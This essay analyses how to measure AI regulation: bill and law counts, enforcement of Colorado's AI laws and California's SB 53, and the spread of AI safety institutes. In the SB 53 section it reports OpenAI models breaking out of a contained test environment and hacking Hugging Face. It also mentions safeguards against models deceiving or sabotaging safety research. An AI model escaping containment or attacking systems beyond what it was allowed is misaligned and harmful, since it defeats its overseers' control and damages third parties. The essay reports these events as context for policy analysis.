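Shares among introduced bills are a poor guide to shares among laws. Langehennig and Roney classed 61.7% of bills as regulatory, which would imply 89 regulatory laws out of 144 if those bills passed as often as others. But MultiState found that 117 of the 144 laws, or 81%, contained some kind of mandate or prohibition. This suggests that regulatory bills pass more often, perhaps because hardly anyone opposes some of them, such as bills against deepfakes. The comparison is rough, since the two teams drew their categories differently and Langehennig and Roney's bills span several years. Enactment rates also vary by state. In the five most common topic areas, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa found that Texas enacted more than a quarter of its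 41 bills, while New York passed relatively few of its 76.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the number at the top of the table, 1,200 state bills, when he argued that 50 states were going in 50 directions, as the Institute for Family Studies (2026) recounts. He wanted a federal standard that would override state rules. Bills are weak evidence for his argument, because a company doesn't have to comply with a bill. The 28 laws are better evidence. Complying with them may well be a nuisance for a small company with customers in many states, but much less of one than complying with 1,200 laws would be.

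### Weighing laws instead of counting them

A tally gives every measure the same weight, whether it tightens or loosens regulation. Stanford HAI counted nearly as many federal AI-related regulations in 2025 (58) as in 2024 (59), but the 2025 total includes the White House's orders against federal and state AI rules and a chip export rule that the government withdrew in May.

Political scientists have long worked on this problem. In *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994*, Clinton and Lapinski (2006) estimated the significance of every public statute that the US Congress passed in that period. They used a method from educational testing to combine the judgements of many raters, such as historians and other scholars who had listed the laws they thought notable. A law's score rises more when it appears on a strict rater's short list than when it appears on a generous rater's long one.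 Researchers can use these estimates, each with a margin of error, instead of counting each law as one.

State AI laws from 2025 can be crudely sorted by whether they appear on MultiState's list of private-sector mandates, the Future of Privacy Forum's list and Stanford HAI's timeline of major policy news. The five laws on all three are California's laws on frontier models, companion chatbots and the marking of AI-generated content, Utah's law on mental health chatbots, and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Most of the 144 laws appear on none. This sorting fits common sense better than a plain total does.

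The results are less convincing near the top. Texas's act ties with California's frontier law, although Texan legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before passing it. New York's frontier law is missing from Stanford's timeline, so it scores below Utah's chatbot law. Raters notice how well known a law is as well as how strong it is, and they read one another's lists, so three mentions may not be three independent judgements. For AI safety, it would be better to score each law on whom it binds, what it requires, who can enforce it and what the penalty is.

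### The test from climate policy

It is hard to test whether the number of AI laws is related to results, because there is no agreed yearly measure of how safely developers behave. Climate researchers can use yearly emissions. Their findings give some support for counting laws, but also good reason to be careful with the counts.

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation*, found that across 133 countries between 1999 and 2016, each additional climate law was associated with a fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output of 0.78% a year over its first three years and 1.79% a year after that. Acts of parliament and countries with a strong rule of law drove the result. So a simple count of laws was informative about emissions, at least on average and in places where laws tend to be obeyed.

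Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, examined 1,500 climate policies from 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They used a statistical method to find sudden, large drops in emissions that the usual trends couldn't explain. They found 63 cases in which such a drop followed a policy or, often, a combination of policies, but most of the 1,500 policies were not followed by one.

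These findings are compatible, because many laws could each cut emissions by about one percent, which would show up in an average across 133 countries but be too small to register as a sudden break. The 63 cases also don't mean that 4% of policies worked, since several policies can share one case. Together, the two papers suggest that a count of laws can be a fair guide to average effort but gives very little information about whether a particular law had a large effect.

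AI is a harder case than climate. Eskander and Fankhauser counted laws that specialists had already identified as climate laws, not every statute with "climate" in it. An equivalent for AI would start from something like MultiState's count of 28 rather than its 144. They also found that the rule of law was important, which suggests that laws on paper matter less where enforcement is weak. A tally of AI laws still includes those that legislatures delay or courts block after passage.

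### When a count is informative

Counts are most useful when the tracker, the date and the kind of law all stay the same. Babwah Brennen compared the same date in two years and found 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by 1 July 2025. The number of states enacting them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. A change in definitions can't explain these falls, though the gap may have narrowed later, because ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, including California. The number of bills seems to have risen over the same period, if Engine's figure of more than 1,500 is comparable with the 1,200 or so that others counted for 2025, so using bills as a proxy for laws would have given the wrong direction.

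Counting only one kind of law helps even more. Babwah Brennen counts two states that enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025 and 14 that did so in the first half of 2026, eight controlled by Republicans and six by Democrats. Most of the new laws build on the earlier ones from California and New York and require operators to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to deal with risks such as self-harm. The laws differ on matters such as checking users' ages, but they are similar enough that the rise from two to 14 is decent evidence that a policy is spreading. A rise from 99 AI laws to 144 is much harder to interpret, because those laws may have little in common.

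Very low counts are also informative, because they leave less room to argue about definitions. According to Stanford HAI, members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed four, and no plausible change in the counting rules would make that a busy year for federal AI law. The count of frontier AI laws is similarly informative. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with such laws by October 2026, after Illinois joined California and New York. Even that count is open to dispute, because earlier in 2026 Connecticut legislators adopted one provision from the California and New York laws, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but left out the risk assessments and incident reports.

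## How many enacted AI laws take effect and are enforced?

Trackers mostly stop following a law once a governor or president has signed it, so their totals don't show how many laws end up in force. The best-known cases suggest that considerably fewer are in force than were signed. Of the five measures in the table below, Colorado's AI Act never took effect, and President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety (EO 14110). The other three are at least partly in force, each with a large exception.

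| Measure | Enacted | What happened next | Duties in force in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | None | None |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 | None; the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A court order blocks it |
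| EU AI Act | June 2024 | The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028 | Bans on some uses since February 2025; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | It took effect on schedule | The main duties, since 22 January 2026 | The government suspended fines for at least a year |
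| Texas's HB 149 | June 2025 | Legislators had already removed most duties on companies | Mainly bans on certain intentional uses, since 1 January 2026 | Only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving companies 60 days to fix a breach |

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue or revoke an executive order quickly because neither step requires Congress's approval.

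The EU's postponement matters less for AI safety than it might seem, because the "high-risk systems" it covers are mostly those that help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, or that form part of regulated products. The duties closest to those in a frontier AI law, such as assessing severe risks from the largest general-purpose models, have applied since August 2025. Scoring each duty separately is therefore more accurate than recording the whole EU AI Act as either postponed or in force.

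South Korea's act is in force, but companies that break it are not fined during an initial grace period. Such a period can be sensible when companies are still waiting for guidance. After it ends, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large AI developer.

Texas's law lost most of its content before it passed. An earlier version would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk of discrimination by their AI systems, much as Colorado's law did. The final act mostly bans developing or using AI with the intent to cause particular harms, and intent is hard to prove.

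### Three AI laws in Colorado

Colorado's AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It was among the most ambitious state AI laws when it passed, though it isn't a frontier AI law, and its later history is well documented.

CAID's *State Spotlight* reports that in an August 2025 special session, legislators delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In October 2025, Governor Jared Polis convened a working group of companies, consumer groups, hospitals and others, which unanimously proposed a narrower law in March 2026.

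On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the Colorado AI Act. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains xAI's argument that the act would violate the right to free speech by forcing developers to rework their models' answers to fit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

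The court has not ruled on whether the act is constitutional. Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause, and a magistrate judge approved it on 27 April. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.

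Polis signed such a law, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It repealed the 2024 act before any of that act's duties took effect, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old act "never implemented". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain AI's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about training data, known risks and limitations. The new law drops the 2024 act's general duty to prevent discrimination. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes it as narrower and focused on transparency.

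The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will probably start later. The state must adopt detailed rules by that date, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Under Chung's order, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to file its request for an injunction. If the state adopted the rules on 1 January and xAI used all its time, xAI would file on 29 January. Even if the court ruled that same day, the attorney general couldn't act on violations that occurred before 13 February, and a ruling could take months. As worded, the order permanently protects companies from enforcement over those violations. The act also gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

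The attorney general's office has also promised to use discretion. It said in a letter accompanying the October draft that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the promise doesn't bind the office later and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect.

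A count of enacted AI laws could include three from Colorado: the 2024 act, the 2025 act that delayed it, and the 2026 replacement. As of early December 2026, none of them had imposed an enforceable duty. CAID's account describes the 2025 act as requiring disclosures and impact assessments, but legislators had cut the bill before passing it so that it only delayed the 2024 act.

### The federal order against state AI laws

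In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and it singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one by passing a federal statute, and a court can strike one down, but a president acting alone has to rely on pressure. The order is therefore an attempt at coercion, and it uses three main tools:

- A litigation task force in the Justice Department, whose job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
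- A list of state AI laws that the Commerce Department considers burdensome, which the order told the department to publish within 90 days.
- Funding conditions, which would deny some federal broadband money to states with laws on the list and could extend to other federal grants.

Litigation has the clearest record so far. Squire Patton Boggs calls the Colorado case the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* also links the case to the task force. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

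Most of the retreat from Colorado's act began before Trump signed the order. Legislators had postponed the act four months earlier, and the working group had been meeting since October. The group proposed a replacement in March, before xAI or the Justice Department had gone to court. Federal pressure may have helped the replacement pass the legislature, and the lawsuit did lead to the freeze on enforcement. But opposition from technology companies, which CAID describes throughout the act's history, probably explains more of the narrowing.

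Lawsuits against state AI laws don't always succeed. xAI also challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law, and that xAI appealed.

The effect on other states is harder to judge. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in the same month as the order, and Illinois enacted one in 2026. But Babwah Brennen's figures show fewer new state AI laws in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

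Federal pressure could explain that fall, but so could other factors. Texas, for example, passed several AI laws in 2025, and its legislature doesn't hold a regular session in even-numbered years. The effect of the funding threat is especially hard to measure, because a legislator who drops a bill to protect the state's broadband money may never say so.

### California's first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents.

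In December 2025, Anthropic released a framework written for the law, and OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

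Both companies had published safety frameworks voluntarily before the law, so the documents are weak evidence that it changed their conduct. SB 53 did make the frameworks binding, and a developer that breaks its own can now be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking that duty. Its first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that the company's older Preparedness Framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, but admitted that its wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The California attorney general's office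 told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The second accusation, in September, is easier to check. Forlini found no risk tiers in the safety reports that OpenAI published with the preview and final versions of GPT-5.6 and with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework instead, but the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with SB 53. A court would have to decide what the newer framework obliges the company to do and publish.

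The dispute also shows a weakness in letting developers write their own rules. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that the choice of rules was "totally up to them". A company is much more likely to break a promise to run a specific test than a promise to take risks seriously. If the state penalises developers for breaking specific promises but tolerates vague ones, they may well write vaguer frameworks.

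Much less is public about incident reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel through which developers send the state's emergency services office incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The first public account of the incidents the office has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

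In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury.

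Attorney General Rob Bonta pursued OpenAI anyway, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November he sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The allegations include deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

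The lawsuit is a serious enforcement action against a frontier developer, but it isn't clear evidence that SB 53 works, because a state can sue over deception or a public nuisance without any law written for AI. The lawsuit also followed an incident that SB 53 did not require developers to report.

The gap has at least led to calls for a stronger law. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked California in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further measures. Mills expects these to include wider incident reporting and outside checks on developers' frameworks.

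The most thorough review of the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which 13 writers produced for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence: developers manage their own risks and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. It found three main things lacking:

- California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess what developers say about them.
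- The state needs to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.
- The state has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance extremely fast.

The first two gaps are serious for a law with this design, because the state has to trust developers without verification if it can't check their claims and doesn't hear about important incidents. Ziosi and colleagues still call the law a critical first step, and they treat some basic matters as choices that California is making now, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

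### Tools that try to measure more than enactment

Researchers have built tools to measure more than the number of AI laws. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built one of them, AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other policy documents. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a language model to score more than 1,000 of these documents on how fully they cover 24 kinds of AI risk and 14 sectors of the economy. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk or sector, 2 means it mentions it briefly, and 3 means it clearly describes governance measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

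*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied the scores to 684 US federal documents. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. Scoring documents this way is better than counting mentions because it separates a passing reference from a detailed plan.

Hung and colleagues then compared this coverage with ratings from 272 experts of how vulnerable each sector is. In slightly simpler symbols, the gap for one risk in one sector is

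gap = V − √(S × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × D

V is the experts' rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. S is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector, and D is the share of those joint mentions that score 3. In an invented example, experts rate a sector at 0.75, a quarter of the documents on the risk mention the sector, and a fifth of those mentions score 3. D′ is then 0.28, the square root is about 0.26, and the gap is about 0.49.

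The gap would still be 0.49 if half of these documents were bills that died in committee and agencies ignored the rest, because the formula doesn't account for whether a document is in force. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their sample mixes enacted and proposed measures, and they say that it mainly measures "documentary attention". Of the six stages, the scores cover attention, introduction and enactment without separating them, and they are based only on published documents.

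AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI. That may be why finance and healthcare seem poorly covered, since both sectors have long had strict rules of their own. It would leave out the kind of general law that Bonta can use against OpenAI.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) wrote *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. The report assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI, using 22 indicators in six groups, on topics such as institutions, technical evaluation, compliance and accountability. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

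The indicators cover compliance checks and incident reporting, so they extend to preparation for enforcement, but they don't show whether an authority has used its powers or whether developers changed their conduct. The assessment relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it can record that a reporting channel exists, but not what people have reported through it if the channel is confidential. Its findings fit the cases above, in which governments found it easier to pass a law or open an office than to check what developers were doing.

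A better index would add evidence from outside the legal texts, including court orders, staff numbers, subpoenas and penalties. It would also compare what developers promise with what they do. The Midas Project did this when it looked for OpenAI's risk tiers in the company's reports on new models. Such checks take much less work than measuring safety directly.

### A checklist for scoring a law

The checklist below scores one duty at a time, as of a stated date. The duty gets one point for each question where public evidence supports a yes.

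1. Does the duty require a defined group, such as large AI developers, to do something specific?
2. Has it taken effect, along with any rules or definitions it depends on?
3. Could an authority penalise a breach that happened today, or does a court order or grace period prevent it?
4. Can the authority find out about breaches, for example by demanding documents?
5. Has it used its powers to enforce this duty in particular?
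6. Has a developer done something that it would not have done without the duty?

On 5 December 2026, the new Colorado act's duty to explain decisions scores one point, for the first question. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework scores four. An analyst should record the answers to the last two questions for SB 53 as unknown, because counting them as "no" would treat missing public evidence as proof that the law had no effect.

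## Did the creation of AI safety institutes spread oversight of AI developers?

The checklist doesn't work for AI safety institutes, because creating one places no duty on developers. Yet people often treat the number of institutes as a sign that governments are overseeing AI companies. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), for example, lists the institutes' expansion among the main policy developments of 2024, alongside its counts of laws.

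The institutes have spread skill in testing AI models much more than authority over the companies that make them. Ten governments belong to the institutes' international network, but only one of their bodies, the EU's AI Office, has clear legal power to make a developer give it access to a model. That power comes from the EU AI Act.

### From two institutes to a network of ten

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Stanford HAI lists Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the EU as pledging institutes at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although Japan had already opened its institute that February.

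Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy were not founding members, and Kenya had not been on Stanford HAI's list.

Governments could join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without having an institute, so counting its ten members at launch overstates how many institutes existed. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". South Korea opened its institute six days after the launch, and France followed in January 2025. Australia announced one in November 2025, after a year as a member.

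India and China set up their own bodies outside the network. In January 2025, India announced an institute that spreads its work across universities and other partners. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared the following month and brings together existing universities and research organisations. Whether either counts as a government institute depends on the definition.

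AI safety institutes are a clearer case of policy diffusion than most AI laws. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that Britain often helped other countries set up similar organisations. Several governments also chose the same name, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Some of this was probably emulation, since most of the institutes had no results to learn from when governments promised to copy them.

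The two founders soon dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes this change to a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announces that Britain would coordinate the network. Canada and Singapore kept "safety" in their institutes' names, and Australia used the word for its new institute after both founders had dropped it.

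The network's new name did not change its work much. Its four founding priorities were research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of more countries, so it had no regulatory role to lose. In July 2025, according to the Australian government (2025), members published the results of their third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

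A year later, the same ten members met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice document, which developers don't have to follow. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, comparing results and keeping records.

### What the ten members have

The member institutes differ so much that knowing a country has one tells us very little. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, reports that the British institute has more than 100 technical specialists. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

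In the table, "none" means that the body lacks the power. "Not found" means only that there was no clear public record of it.

| Member | Body and legal basis | Budget and staff | Power to demand access to models | Tests before release | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Part of a government department; no statute gives it powers over developers | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical specialists | None | Yes, if developers agree | Test results, tools and guidance |
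| United States | Division of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year; staff not found | None | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Test reports, until it stopped publishing in 2026 |
| EU | AI Office, part of the European Commission; enforces the EU AI Act | Not found | Yes, for general-purpose models | Not found | Guidance for developers |
| South Korea | Part of a public research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
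| Japan | Part of a public technology agency | Not found | Not found | Not found | Guidance on testing |
| Singapore | Based at a university | Not found | Not found | Not found | Joint tests of AI agents; a paper on testing whole AI systems |
| Canada | Government institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024; staff not found | Not found | Not found | A research agenda with Australia; a paper on sharing test results |
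| France | Group of existing public bodies | Not found | Not found | Not found | A paper on priorities for testing |
| Australia | Government institute, announced in November 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Contributions to joint tests; a research agenda with Canada |
| Kenya | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Only the British and American bodies have a clear public record of testing models before release. This is partly because most leading developers are American, and a small institute elsewhere has little to offer them in return for early access. An institute can still do useful work on models that are already public, and it can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

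Australia's early membership shows that a member needed little in-house capacity. For the 2025 joint exercise, the government named four organisations that made its technical contributions: a branch of the national science agency, a university institute, a non-profit and a security company. This is a reasonable way for a smaller country to take part, but it is very different from employing over 100 specialists.

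### Seventeen days without access

The British institute is the network's strongest case for relying on voluntary access, because leading developers had let it test their models before release for most of its existence. But in September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had made the model available only to certain American organisations.

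On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. An American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

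The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) dates the first report of the change to 11 October. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed the next day that the institute was evaluating the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days. That matches the time between the two news reports, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was longer for at least one developer.

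None of this broke British law, because the institute had no legal power to demand access to the models. The developers also had good reason to do what their own government asked. The quick recovery shows that diplomacy can restore voluntary access, but a foreign government can still interrupt the institute's main work with a request to two companies.

A legal power would have helped only in part. It would have let Britain block the sale of untested models there, but Britain still couldn't have stopped the White House from pressuring American companies. A developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might have released its model later in Britain, or not at all.

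### Who oversees developers in Washington

The American body now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026.

The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

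Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had made the request to withhold models from Britain.

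Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since the centre could gain influence over decisions while the public learns less about its findings.

The White House took more control over the release of new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

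A count of institutes would not show any of this, because the United States had one in 2024 and one in 2026. The government's control over frontier developers had grown a good deal by then, but it came from the White House and involved deciding who may use a model, which is different from checking whether the model is safe.

On safety itself, the administration has mostly relied on companies' promises. In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reports that his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. His AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. This sounds more like a requirement, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

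### Why a form can spread without its function

Sociologists and development researchers have two well-known explanations for why governments and other organisations might copy a structure without copying what it does.

The older one is decoupling. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because other people expect them to. These structures bring respect, money or protection from criticism, even if they do little for the organisation's work. If a structure's official purpose gets in the way of that work, managers can keep the structure but separate it from what staff do. They then avoid close inspections, which would reveal the gap. For example, a company might create an ethics committee to reassure investors and never show it a product before launch.

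The second explanation is isomorphic mimicry, which Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock develop in *Building State Capability* (2017). They borrow the idea from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. In their account, a government copies the outward features of a successful foreign institution, such as its laws and organisation chart, and outside funders reward it for the resemblance. The government then has less reason to build an institution that works, so copying can delay real improvement.

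Decoupling predicts that a body's daily work will differ from its official purpose. Mimicry also predicts that the copied body will bring outside rewards and then stop improving.

Neither describes the British institute well. The network's founding statement calls its members "technical organisations" and doesn't commit them to regulating anyone. If a body promises to test models and then tests them, its form matches its function. Observers are mistaken when they count a testing body as a regulator.

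The American centre looks more like decoupling, because it is responsible for assessing new models but has no permanent head and has stopped publishing. Its staff may still be testing models in private, however, and the White House says it wants American reviews of every new frontier model. Without the centre's reports, outsiders can't tell how much testing it does or what happens when a model performs badly.

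Australia is the best candidate for mimicry, since it joined the network long before it had an institute. But it was open about relying on outside organisations, and it later announced an institute. Membership may have encouraged the government to build one, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The Australian government's list of attendees at the network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver doesn't include Kenya, but one absence is weak evidence of what the country does on AI safety.

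### Regulators spread too, but with powers

The spread of regulatory agencies is a useful comparison. *The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies* (2011), by Jacint Jordana, David Levi-Faur and Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, studied the creation of these agencies from the 1920s onwards in 48 countries and 16 sectors, such as telecommunications, electricity and finance. It found that agencies spread both between countries and between sectors. For example, a government might create an electricity regulator because other countries had one, or because it already had a similar agency for telecommunications.

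Many of the governments that created telecommunications regulators may have been following fashion, but these regulators usually have legal powers to set rules, demand information and penalise companies. Even a government that creates one mainly to look modern usually ends up with an agency that could act. The original AI safety institutes, in Britain and the United States, had no such powers, so an exact copy would lack them too.

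The comparison is limited because Jordana and colleagues measured when governments created agencies, not how well those agencies regulated. Their work shows that an organisational form can spread widely with legal powers attached, but an agency with strong powers on paper can still be too weak or too close to its industry to use them.

The finding about sectors may be the more useful one for AI. If governments tend to extend a model they already use at home, AI oversight could develop from existing regulators for cybersecurity, finance or data protection, without a new AI institute. Britain's latest proposal, described below, builds on cybersecurity regulation.

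### What an institute can do without powers

There is a good case that institutes matter even if they can't compel developers to act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. If developers fixed them because of the institute's tests, the institute changed their conduct without any law. That would be a jump from attention straight to the last of the six stages of policy change.

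The evidence that AI safety institutes spread oversight of AI developers is incomplete. It is easier to document that an institute found a vulnerability than to show that the developer fixed it, or that the developer wouldn't have found it alone. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it. When the British institute tests a model, the developer still decides whether to release it.

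The institute also built Inspect, free software that several national institutes, including the American one, use to run tests. Sharing software makes results easier to compare and saves each new institute from writing its own. This is probably the clearest example of the network spreading the ability to run tests as well as the name "AI safety institute".

Some of the AI Security Institute's research doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. The institute compared the cyber skills of open and closed models and found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use such findings to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone with enough computing power.

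Institutes can also make later laws easier to write by working out what counts as proper testing of AI models, which a legislature might then require of developers. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement among the network's members that a test should have a clear objective, that others should be able to repeat it, and that evaluators should report their uncertainty. Members had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, or how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities. A law that ignored these questions would leave companies and regulators to argue about them.

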